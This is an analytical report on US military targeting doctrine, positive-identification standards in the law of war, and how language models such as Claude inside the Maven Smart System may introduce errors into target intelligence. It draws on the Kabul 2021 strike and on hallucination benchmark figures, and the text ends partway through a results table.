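# Can language models meet positive identification standards in military targeting?

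## How targets are nominated and where language models enter

Positive identification (PID) is the step in military targeting where an armed force establishes, with the certainty its rules require, that what it intends to attack is a lawful target. US rules of engagement usually require "reasonable certainty", which has no official numerical value. A lawful target may be a person, such as an enemy fighter, or a military objective, which is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. Radar stations nearly always meet this definition in wartime, but schools normally do not.

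Language models, the text-prediction systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, are a recent addition to this work. Claude was already running inside the main US targeting platform when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. How serious a language model's mistake is depends a good deal on the job it was doing. An analyst can check a garbled summary against the original report, but there may be no original to check when a model proposes a building that nobody had thought of attacking. Telling these jobs apart takes some knowledge of how a building gets onto a target list.

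### From database entry to strike

The American procedure is the joint targeting cycle, which has six phases that can overlap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 targeting doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60*, sets out the cycle, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) shows that officers still learn the phases in the same form. The example used here is a fictional building called the workshop, a long shed beside a railway siding where an enemy army repairs the trucks that carry and launch its ballistic missiles.

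The workshop's record as a target begins in a peacetime database. Each regional US command keeps a database of targets for its war plans, and every target's file carries an identifier from an approved national database. The long-standing national database is the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) Modernized Integrated Database, which the Joint Targeting School's student guide lists among the systems that support joint strikes. Suppose a DIA analyst entered the workshop nine years ago as "vehicle repair, missile forces". That entry is now the authoritative record. People who later handle the target start from it, so its date matters about as much as its content.

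In **Phase 1**, the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' forces in the operation, sets the objectives (here, to stop missile launches), the priorities among targets, and the criteria for identifying them. The commander also decides who may approve targets.

In **Phase 2**, target development, the workshop becomes a target. Intelligence analysts start with a whole system and break it into parts. The Joint Chiefs' example divides a ballistic missile force into launcher trucks, resupply vehicles, command links, weather radars, fuel stores and other components, and a repair workshop would fit among these. The analyst asks how soon its loss would affect missile launches and how fast the enemy could replace it. If the effect would be prompt and replacement slow, the analyst submits a target development nomination and opens an electronic target folder, which holds the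 intelligence, planning and legal information on the site. The folder must pass through basic, intermediate and advanced stages, each with minimum data requirements detailed in the annexes to a 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction. Aftergood (2016), who publicised that instruction, highlighted a passage in bold type where the Pentagon acknowledges that poor diligence at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions".

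Once the folder meets the intermediate standard, the workshop goes onto a candidate target list and faces two checks. In *vetting*, agencies across the intelligence community examine whether the site does what the folder describes. In *validation*, a board confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or of mixed civilian and military use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies, and the commander does not have to follow the agencies' findings. As a result, if the workshop closed five years ago and a furniture maker moved in, a validation board that relies on the folder could still validate the site, because the folder describes a missile-truck workshop, which is a lawful target.

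After validation, the workshop joins the joint target list, or the restricted target list if conditions attach to it. Planners must also consult the no-strike list, a separate register of protected places such as schools and hospitals. A component, such as the air component, then nominates the workshop a second time by asking to strike it in a particular period. The staff merge these requests into one ranked draft, which can hold more targets than the force can hit, so they draw a cut line. "Nomination" can therefore mean either starting a target's folder or asking for a strike. An error introduced when the folder is started has much longer to become accepted as fact.

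In **phase 3**, a specialist called a weaponeer works out which munition, and how many, would put the workshop out of action. Trained and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians and civilian objects around the target, a procedure called collateral damage estimation (CDE). The Joint Chiefs do not allow a casualty number alone to settle the decision.

In **Phase 4**, the commander approves, rejects or changes the draft list. The folder is long by this point, so targeting officers condense it into a brief, and the joint force commander normally hears a summary of a plan built on such briefs. The staff judge advocate, the staff's lawyer, advises on the law of war and on how to read the rules of engagement, but the commander decides. The cycle therefore regularly needs condensed text for this decision, and condensing text is the most obvious use for a language model.

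In **phase 5** a unit plans and flies the mission. The Joint Chiefs ask for particular attention to PID and renewed validation in this phase because conditions change after approval. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers who said that human reviewers look at planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. **Phase 6** is damage assessment. If the cranes still work, the workshop may go back on the target list.

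All of this describes a *deliberate* target, one that planners know about in advance. If a launcher truck drives out of the workshop at night and nobody had scheduled a strike on it, the staff use *dynamic* targeting, usually within the current 24-hour period. This has six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. PID is part of the fix step. The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standards of rigour to both kinds of target, but may accept less detail for a fleeting one if the intelligence is sufficient for the operational and legal requirements. Someone relying on a model's summary may have weeks to read the underlying reports on the workshop, but only minutes to read those on the truck.

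### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match a huge body of human writing. They then train it further to produce answers that people or automatic tests rate as good.

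Suppose an analyst asks about the workshop, and the model has written "The building is a repair facility subordinate to the". A unit name has to come next. If the documents supplied to the model name the unit, it will usually copy the name correctly. If they don't, some names are still more probable than others, and the model may print one of them in the same tone. A statement like this, which the sources or the facts do not support, is called a hallucination. Developers train models to admit ignorance, but the admission comes from the same calculation of which words are probable, and that calculation does not check the finished sentence against the facts. Supplying the right documents reduces the problem but does not remove it. A model can still merge two sites, drop a date, or state as fact something an analyst called possible. The Brennan Center notes in an explainer on military AI that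 chatbots make some obvious errors and some that are harder to detect. An invented unit designation in the correct format would be very hard to detect.

News reports often use "AI" for image-recognition models and scoring systems as well as language models. An image-recognition model takes in pixels and returns a label, such as "truck", and a position. A scoring system takes in recorded facts about a person or a place and returns a number or a recommendation. The known wartime examples are Israel's Lavender, which rates people as suspected militants, and its Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) counts both among the military decision-support systems now in use. Testers can run an image model over thousands of labelled pictures and count the wrong labels. A language model's errors are harder to count, because an error may be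 one clause in an otherwise correct paragraph, and somebody has to read the sources to find it.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, analyses or ranks information for a human who makes the decision. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir took over.

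*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description of the Pentagon's Maven system. Maven puts satellite and drone imagery, radar, signals intelligence and documents onto a single map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it 179 data sources. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. A user can pick one, compare the available aircraft or launchers by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all on one screen. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

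Most of this does not need language models, and much of it predates them. Language models come in through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Company documents that CSIS reviewed list a tool for working with files the user uploads, a studio for building assistants on an organisation's own information, and a no-code way to build functions that run on a language model. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said a model can also take in thousands of detections from image recognition and look for patterns over time. This is useful, but if image recognition mislabels an object, the model can repeat the error in a confident sentence.

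An unnamed official credited language models with a fivefold gain in the system's targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat the best-known figure, that 20 people with Maven did targeting work that took 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS traces that figure to a series of army exercises, so it compares work done in exercises with work done in a war. These figures all measure throughput rather than accuracy. CSIS asserts that the speed comes without any loss of analytical rigour, but gives no error rate to support this.

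Use of Maven has spread quickly. It had about 20,000 users in 2025 and 50,000 in January 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said it had over 100,000 by September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. Many of these users presumably never work on targeting, since the National Guard Bureau is among the recipients.

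Claude was the first leading commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and CSIS credits it with powering Maven's language functions up to the time of writing. In early 2026, however, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. A different supplier's model would have different error rates but could be used for much the same tasks.

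### Four jobs for a model

| Role | What the model does with the workshop | What an error affects |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | Condenses forty intelligence reports into a page for the folder or the brief | The reader's picture of what the building is |
| Answering questions | Replies to "Which units have used this shed since spring?" | Whatever the analyst was trying to check |
| Ranking an existing list | Places the workshop twelfth among 300 validated targets | The order of attack, and which targets fall above the cut line |
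| Proposing new targets | Puts forward a shed that no analyst had nominated | The first nomination, on which the whole folder rests |

The last role carries the more obvious risk, because the claim that a building is military may originate with the model. Ranking is also risky, even though people have already validated every target on the list. Busy staff use the ranking to decide where to spend their time, so an outdated entry that would have been left alone at number 280 can be scheduled for a strike if the model moves it to number 12.

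These uses of language models also overlap. An analyst who asks "Which buildings near the siding could support missile launchers?" is in effect requesting new targets. A summary that wrongly assigns a furniture factory to a missile brigade gives an analyst a reason to nominate the factory, even though nobody asked the model to propose targets.

### What Claude is reported to have done in Iran

The Washington Post reported that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of Maven, in which Claude was embedded (reproduced in The News International, *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, 2026). Some accounts say Claude picked 1,000 targets that day, but that figure seems to be mistaken. Two people familiar with the system told the Post that during planning, "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", with coordinates and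 an order of importance (quoted in Reece, 4 March 2026).

The 1,000 were therefore strikes, and the suggestions numbered in the hundreds. *Claude AI has selected over 1,000 targets in the US-Israeli war* (Blake, 2026), a World Socialist Web Site piece, cites the Post for the claim that Claude itself generated about 1,000 ranked targets on day one, with weapons recommendations and automated legal justifications. The Decoder traces the weapons and legal functions to the Guardian, which attributed them to Palantir's system. India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran and hit 1,000 targets* (2026) also conflates the two numbers, describing a platform that served to "identify and strike" nearly 1,000 targets.

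Apart from the 1,000 figure, sources also disagree about Claude's role in producing targets. The New York Times (2026), in its report on the strike that hit a school in Minab, wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" and that it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) agrees. Drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it describes Claude as an add-on that makes no direct targeting recommendations and helps Maven's other parts work together. Albergotti similarly writes that Maven can suggest possible targets, while Claude scans and summarises documents.

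These accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because the Post's sentence is about Maven with Claude inside it and the Times's is about Claude alone. A report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the US version of Maven as running *in part* on Claude. Both sentences are true if the databases supplied the known sites, image recognition supplied the new detections, and Claude pulled the reports together and helped put the results in order. The Times's wording also rules out less than it seems to. In doctrine, no software creates a target, since a site becomes one only when people develop and validate it. But an officer who receives a "point of interest" has a reason to open a folder, which is close in substance to a first nomination.

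Some accounts describe what the software can do rather than what anyone did with it. Klare writes that commanders *can* use Maven and Claude together to generate target lists by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists after each round of damage reports. Palantir's 2023 demonstration, in which an analyst asks an assistant for courses of action, illustrated planned features. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, was describing the whole platform when he told a Palantir conference in March that Maven now goes from identifying a target to striking it in one system.

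The evidence for actual use in the war is strongest for summarising, which Albergotti reports directly and which matches the document tools in Palantir's own material. Those tools make question-answering likely too, though the accounts of it are mostly demonstrations. The claims that models ranked targets and proposed new ones rest on the Post's two unnamed sources, and on proposing new targets, the Times and Defense One suggest otherwise for Claude alone. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Both statements are about the last step in the cycle and could be true with a model in any of the four roles, so they don't help establish which roles models played.

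## The certainty that law and doctrine require

Admiral Cooper gave an assurance that humans make the final decision, but he did not specify how sure they must be. For American forces, the standard should be positive identification (PID). But the term has two official definitions, one about method and one about confidence, and a target nomination can meet either without meeting the other.

### Two definitions of positive identification

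The glossary of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) defines PID by method, as an identification that comes from observing and analysing a target's characteristics. The methods include visual recognition, electronic support systems (which pick up a target's radio and radar emissions), and friend-or-foe systems, which send a coded query and wait for the right reply. Others are recognising an object that does not cooperate, for instance from how it reflects radar, and "other physics-based identification techniques". The list seems meant for aircraft and vehicles, and the definition does not set a degree of certainty.

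The threshold definition of PID comes from rules of engagement, the directives that tell forces when, where, how and against whom they may use force (Human Rights Watch, *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement*, 2026). The rules-of-engagement cards that US commands issued to ground troops in the Iraq war define PID as "reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target". Schmitt and Schauss take this wording from the Army's 2017 *Operational Law Handbook*, which reprinted the cards. Their *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) dates the standard to the start of combat in Afghanistan and Iraq, when the military wanted a version of the civilian-combatant distinction that soldiers could apply on the ground. The cards' definition does not restrict how a soldier becomes certain.

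The fictional missile-truck repair shed shows how the definitions differ in practice. Suppose a drone camera films a heavy truck backing into the shed. The footage allows visual recognition of the truck, but it can't show whether the people inside repair missile launchers. An intercepted work order and a reliable informant might together make an officer reasonably certain that they do, even with no sensor pointed at the building. Many fixed targets are like this, because their status depends on their function.

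Language models mostly work on that part of the problem. A model that condenses reports on the workshop contributes at most to the "analysis" half of the method definition, because it observes nothing itself. Any observation is in the reports it condenses.

Under the same 2015 instruction, the regional and functional commands set their own PID procedures and requirements for both target development and the strike, so anyone reviewing a nomination needs the document that was in force in that command. The Joint Chiefs also reworded one of the basic questions in the CDE procedure to reflect that PID is not primarily the CDE analyst's job. A completed collateral damage estimate is therefore poor evidence that anyone confirmed the target's identity.

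### Articles 50 and 52 of Additional Protocol I

Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law of war but never looser. The main treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States is not one of them. It generally accepts the targeting provisions as customary law, which binds states because they follow it in practice and consider it a legal obligation.

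Article 52(2) defines a military objective. An object must contribute to military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer an advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". "Use" means present use, while "purpose" means the enemy's future use of the object. The workshop meets the definition while mechanics are repairing launcher trucks there. If a furniture maker has moved in, it no longer does, unless there is evidence that the army is coming back. The nine-year-old database entry cannot establish whether the workshop meets the definition now.

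Schmitt and Schauss think people neglect the test of military advantage. In their example, some enemy troops will one day cross a remote bridge, but nobody can say whether destroying it would affect the enemy's operations. The attacker knows exactly what the bridge is but is still uncertain whether it is a military objective.

Two further provisions deal with doubt. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, a house or a school, is not contributing to military action.

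Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, note in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the article on objects leaves out things without a purely civilian purpose, such as transport and communications facilities, and applies only to questions about how an object is used. It clearly covers a school but may not cover a long shed beside a railway siding. Schmitt and Schauss, by contrast, consider it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on other objects.

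Hardly anyone reads the two provisions literally, because they would then forbid an attack whenever any doubt existed, and very few attacks in any war would be lawful. The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 never settled how much doubt should rule out an attack. They rejected a Belgian and British proposal that the presumption apply to a person until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act.

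Governments and expert groups have since supplied their own wording. Britain recognises only "substantial doubt", and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. The 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on civilians who join in fighting calls for the certainty that is reasonably achievable given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. A manual on air and missile warfare sets the threshold at the level of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back. These formulas differ a good deal in tone, but none contains a number. There is wide agreement that speculation is never enough.

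### Section 5.4.3 of the Law of War Manual

The Department of Defense sets out its reading of the law in its Law of War Manual, which prevails where the U.S. Army field manual on land warfare conflicts with it. The Law of War Manual represents the department's view and not necessarily that of the whole government, as the department's General Counsel, Caroline Krass, noted in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

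From 2015 until 2023 the Manual denied that customary law contained any legal presumption of civilian status for people or objects. It said a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, and might encourage enemy fighters to hide among civilians, which would put civilians in more danger. Nasu and Watts trace this position partly to W. Hays Parks, a combat veteran and Pentagon lawyer who thought a presumption put the whole burden on the attacking side. Several prominent academics called the denial a plain legal error. In March 2022 Krass promised a congressional committee that she would review it.

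The revised section 5.4.3 appeared in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, quotes the new text at length. The main requirements are these:

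- The decision-maker needs an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective.
- The belief has to rest on the available information and on professional judgment. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.
- Speculation is not enough. The Manual's example is a man of military age about whom nothing else is known.
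- Commanders who meet these conditions, and who take feasible precautions to verify the target, may attack "even if they have some doubt".

How much this changed is disputed. Michael Meier, then the Army's senior civilian adviser on the law of war, welcomed the revision in the opening post of the Articles of War series (2023). He argued that it corrected a misstatement of the law and brought the text into line with existing US practice. He could point to the Army's field manual, which already instructed soldiers to treat people and objects of doubtful status as civilian.

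Nasu and Watts think the revision went too far. The Protocol's rules apply only when there is doubt, whereas the Manual's presumption applies from the start in every case, so soldiers seem to begin by assuming that everything around them is civilian. They also regard the presumption's status in customary law as unsettled, and they worry that it will cause hesitation in combat and create new grounds for accusing US troops of unlawful killing. From the negotiators' deliberate choice of "considered" over "presumed" in the article on persons, they infer that the negotiators wanted something less legalistic than a presumption. That inference is questionable, because three participants in the conference wrote in a leading commentary, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, that the change avoided a clash with the rules on prisoners of war and did not alter the meaning.

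Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, makes what is probably the most useful point for someone reviewing a target, that a commander seems to need the same information as before the 2023 change. Previously, the commander started with no presumption about a person or building and needed information showing that it was a military objective. Now the commander must presume that it is civilian until he or she has that information. Voss expects the new presumption to have some psychological effect. She also finds a clearer requirement of reasonableness in the new text, whereas the old text relied more on good faith alone.

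If Voss is right, the presumption matters most when a folder turns out to contain little evidence. Once a reviewer discards an invented unit designation and a summary that misquoted its source, there may be no evidence left of what the workshop is. The reviewer then does not have to prove that it makes furniture. The old text also barred attacks based on speculation, so the legal result would have been the same, but a reviewer might have taken longer to reach it.

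Voss also points to parts of the Manual that did not change. Under one of them, civilians take a direct part in hostilities if they "effectively and substantially contribute" to the enemy's ability to sustain combat operations. On a broad reading, this might include workers at an oil refinery that funds the war. The wider the definition of a lawful target, the easier it is to be certain that someone falls within it, so a reviewer needs to know which definition the nominating staff were using before asking how sure they were.

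The 2023 revision was the Manual's third, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*. There seems to have been no further revision by December 2026, so section 5.4.3 presumably still stands as quoted above. However, Human Rights Watch wrote in March 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had removed senior military lawyers, replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished "civilian environment teams", whose job was to help limit harm to civilians. Because the standard depends on professional judgment, these changes can affect how it is applied.

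### Why no percentage

In the revised Manual, the Pentagon disclaims any "fixed standard of evidence or proof" and warns in a footnote against reading the presumption as if courtroom rules of evidence governed combat. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, agrees in a later post in the Articles of War series (2023). He points out that targeting staff often work from information that no court would admit, and that it can still be a sound basis for a decision.

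There are better reasons for not setting a single figure for certainty than the informality of war. The same figure would have to cover a tank in open desert and a man digging beside a road, although the time available and the harm a mistake could do differ greatly between them. It would also be hard to compute honestly. An analyst who is "90% sure" about the workshop is reporting a feeling about one building, because there is no set of a thousand similar workshops to check it against. Voss describes the real process as intuitive and based on experience.

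Voss acknowledges two opposite worries about the rule's lack of a number. Commanders may hesitate because they don't know how sure they need to be, or they may exploit the vagueness because no one can hold them to it. The second worry seems more serious for an investigator, because "reasonable certainty" can describe almost any state of mind after the event unless somebody wrote down at the time what the certainty was based on. A model's measured error rates can inform the judgment of whether a commander is reasonably certain, but they can't replace it.

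### Should the required certainty vary?

Schmitt and Schauss give the fullest argument that the law sets no single threshold of certainty. They start from the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Under that rule, a larger advantage can justify more harm. They apply the same reasoning to mistaken identity, arguing that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable.

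They put this as an inequality. An attack on a possible military objective is lawful when

*value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of that harm*

For the workshop, the probability on the left is the product of three terms: the chance that the building is a missile-truck workshop, the chance that the bomb wrecks it, and the strength of the link between wrecking it and fewer missile launches. The link is weak if the enemy has six other workshops. The probability on the right is the chance that the building is something else, multiplied by the chance that the bomb wrecks it. "Unintended harm" here means harm from hitting the wrong thing. The proportionality rule separately covers harm to people living next to a correctly identified workshop.

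Schmitt and Schauss insist that the formula is only a way of thinking and that nobody should feed numbers into it. Some algebra, which is not in their article, does make its consequences easier to see. Assume that the bomb is equally likely to wreck the shed whoever occupies it, so that this term cancels. Let *p* be the probability that the identification is right, *A* the military value of the effect (already discounted for a weak link), and *H* the harm of destroying a furniture factory and killing its workers. The condition becomes

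*p × A > (1 − p) × H*, which rearranges to *p > H / (A + H)*.

If *A* and *H* are equal, *p* must be above 50%, so the identification only has to be more likely right than wrong. If the harm is nine times the advantage, *p* must be above 90%. If the advantage is four times the harm, *p* only has to be above 20%.

The 20% case is the best argument for a fixed minimum. At 20%, the shed is four times as likely to be a furniture factory as a missile workshop, so it would be odd to say anyone had identified it as a workshop. Schmitt and Schauss accept that a very valuable target may justify an attack despite a significant likelihood of misidentification. They also accept that speculation is never enough, but a 20% chance backed by some real intelligence is not obviously speculation.

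Two scholars they discuss would set the minimum higher. Adil Haque argues that an attacker must at least reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. The evidence for that belief must clearly outweigh the evidence against it, and there must be enough evidence to justify forming any belief at all. Above this minimum, Haque's standard also varies, rising steeply as the target's military value falls, because he thinks mistakenly killing an innocent person is morally worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one. His article is about people, not buildings, but the reasoning carries over fairly easily.

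Geoffrey Corn borrows his thresholds from American search-and-seizure law, where police need more information for more intrusive actions:

| Kind of target | Information required, by analogy |
|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers and military equipment | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects normally in civilian use | Probable cause |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Preponderance (more likely than not) |
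| Unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities | Roughly, clear and convincing proof |

Schmitt and Schauss reject both schemes as less faithful to existing law than their own. They are probably right about the law, since Britain, the ICRC and the revised Manual all make the required certainty depend on circumstances. But US forces must also follow their rules of engagement. If those rules demand reasonable certainty, that order sets a minimum whether or not the law does. One chance in five is not "reasonable certainty" on any ordinary reading. Schmitt and Schauss dislike the term PID because they think that "positive" suggests a fixed threshold and that commanders sometimes use PID to impose policies stricter than the law. Their objection concerns what PID proves about international law, so forces must still follow the order. Policy can also set a higher standard, as it did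 in 2013, when the White House required "near certainty" about the target for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

The disagreement also matters less for deliberate targets than for fleeting ones. The usual reasons for accepting more doubt are that time is short or that troops are in danger. Neither normally applies to a workshop that has been in a database for nine years. If planners have weeks to re-examine it, even the contextual approach requires a high degree of certainty. The two approaches differ mainly over valuable targets that may soon be gone, such as a launcher truck or a suspected car bomb.

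### The Kabul strike of August 2021

The best-known recent test of how the US military judges an honest mistake is its drone strike on a suspected car bomb in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and some 170 Afghans at the city's airport during the evacuation. On the day of the strike, US drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours. The team watching believed that the driver was working for the Afghan branch of Islamic State and that the containers being loaded into his car held explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. A Hellfire missile killed him and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

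General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first called it a "righteous strike". By mid-September Central Command had admitted the mistake, and its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, said the team had acted in the "earnest belief" that they were preventing an imminent attack. Few people doubted the belief was sincere, so the question was whether it was reasonable.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and reported in November that he had found no violation of the law, including the law of war. He attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought the child would have been easy to miss in real time. He considered the team's conclusion wrong but not unreasonable given the information they had.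 He recommended new procedures to counter confirmation bias. In December the Pentagon announced that it would not discipline anyone.

The finding fits the standard as Schmitt and Schauss describe it. Another bombing at the airport would have been a disaster, and waiting was risky. Said assessed the decision by what the team knew, and the ten deaths did not by themselves make it unlawful. Judging a decision this way can also take a long time. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law of war is badly suited to giving the public the quick clarity it wants after an attack kills civilians. It was clear within days who had died in Kabul, but it took more than nine weeks to establish officially what the team had reasonably believed.

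Still, the Kabul finding is weak authority for a generous reading of "reasonable". An officer of the same department made it, the full report was classified, and no court reviewed it. A stricter investigator than Said might also question whether a belief shaped by confirmation bias was reasonable. Once the team had decided that the Corolla was the right car, they saw ordinary errands as preparations for an attack, and eight hours of watching strengthened a belief that the facts did not support.

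The 2023 Manual lists practices to reduce such biases as an example of precautions that go beyond what the law requires. Boothby disagrees. He thinks that if a military knows that a bias leads to misidentified targets, and knows that training or a "red team" assigned to challenge the analysis can reduce it, then the legal duty to take feasible precautions includes using those methods. His view seems right, and it would make a repeat of Kabul harder to excuse, since the Pentagon has now documented the problem.

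### What this implies for a fallible tool

People can meet the standard and still be wrong. It requires an honest belief with a reasonable basis in the information available. In Said's judgment, the Kabul team did not breach it, even though they were wrong about everything that mattered. A language model's mistakes therefore do not disqualify it as a source. Commanders rely on informants, who sometimes lie, and on analysts, who sometimes misread photographs. The Manual allows people to rely on information from "other persons or means", a phrase broad enough to include software.

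An officer must hold the honest belief, since a model cannot, and the officer's grounds must include some reason to trust the model's output. An officer might trust an informant because his past reports were accurate and he can explain how he knows what he reports. Boothby distinguishes considering information from relying on it, and suggests that decision-makers consider everything relevant and then rely on what they find most reliable. A model's summary of forty reports may be well worth considering, but whether an officer can reasonably rely on its one sentence about the workshop depends on whether that sentence matches a report and how good that report is.

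Sincerity is a particularly weak safeguard here because fluent, confident text easily produces honest belief. Protection therefore depends almost entirely on the requirement that the belief be reasonable. That requirement applies even when the model happens to be right. If the only ground for bombing the shed was a unit designation that the model made up, the identification had no reasonable basis, even if mechanics were repairing launchers inside.

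The dispute between the Protocol's wording and the Manual's also matters more in practice when a model writes the summary. On Nasu and Watts's reading, the Protocol protects a doubtful building only when the attacker has doubts. Suppose an analyst writes that the shed is "possibly" still in military use, and the model's summary leaves out "possibly". The commander reading the summary has no doubt, so the presumption doesn't apply. Under the Manual's 2023 text, the commander starts from the presumption and has to find information that overcomes it. That gives the commander a reason to ask which report the claim came from, and that report still includes the word "possibly".

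In Schmitt and Schauss's sliding scale, the target's value and the probability that it is correctly identified are separate inputs, but a model can distort both with one false sentence. If it wrongly describes the shed as the only repair site for an entire missile brigade, the specific detail makes the identification look firmer. It also makes the shed look more valuable, which lowers the certainty that the commander thinks is necessary. A reviewer who accepts this approach should therefore check the source of both the identification and the estimate of the target's importance. If both come from the same generated paragraph, the target's importance is no reason to accept more doubt about what it is.

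## Testing a model before it handles target intelligence

A language model's test results are its closest equivalent to an informant's track record. Someone reviewing a target nomination needs to know how often the model misreports a folder of intelligence about a building. AI companies and benchmarking firms publish many test results, but few measure this.

### Five errors to test for

The examples below are invented and concern the fictional missile-truck workshop, which a furniture maker may by now have taken over.

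| Error | What the reports contain | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated detail | Nothing about deliveries | "Forty launcher axles arrived on 3 May" |
| Dropped caveat | "A source of unknown reliability saw a launcher inside" | "A source saw a launcher inside" |
| Two places merged | Launchers at a depot three kilometres north of the shed | "Launchers are parked at the shed" |
| Old fact given as current | A nine-year-old entry, "vehicle repair, missile forces" | "The shed repairs vehicles for the missile forces" |
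| Guess worded as a finding | Two lorries arriving at night | "Night deliveries confirm missile work" |

Merging can also happen with people, usually when two men share a name.

The fabricated axles are probably the easiest error to catch, because a search of the folder finds no mention of them. The merged sentence is harder to catch because somebody did see launchers near the siding, so a hurried check seems to support it. The inference in the last row might be right, and human analysts often make similar ones, but the word "confirm" is a mistake because readers can't tell from it that they are reading an inference they need to weigh.

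Testers can miss an out-of-date fact if they score a summary only by comparing it with its sources. The sentence about the missile forces would pass, because the database entry does describe the shed that way. Researchers call this kind of match *faithfulness*. A test for targeting also has to score whether the sentence is true of the building today, because that determines whether the shed is a military objective.

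### What a "hallucination rate" measures

The most widely quoted hallucination rates come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

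It would be easy to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong more than half the time, but it isn't. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the test behind these figures, defines the rate as

*incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + questions not attempted)*

The rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right, and measures how often it answered those wrongly when it could have admitted ignorance. Out of 100 questions, Argon gets 48 right and answers about two of the other 52 wrongly, which gives a rate of 4%.

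The firm also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Any two of the three measures give the third, so a little arithmetic fills in this table:

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
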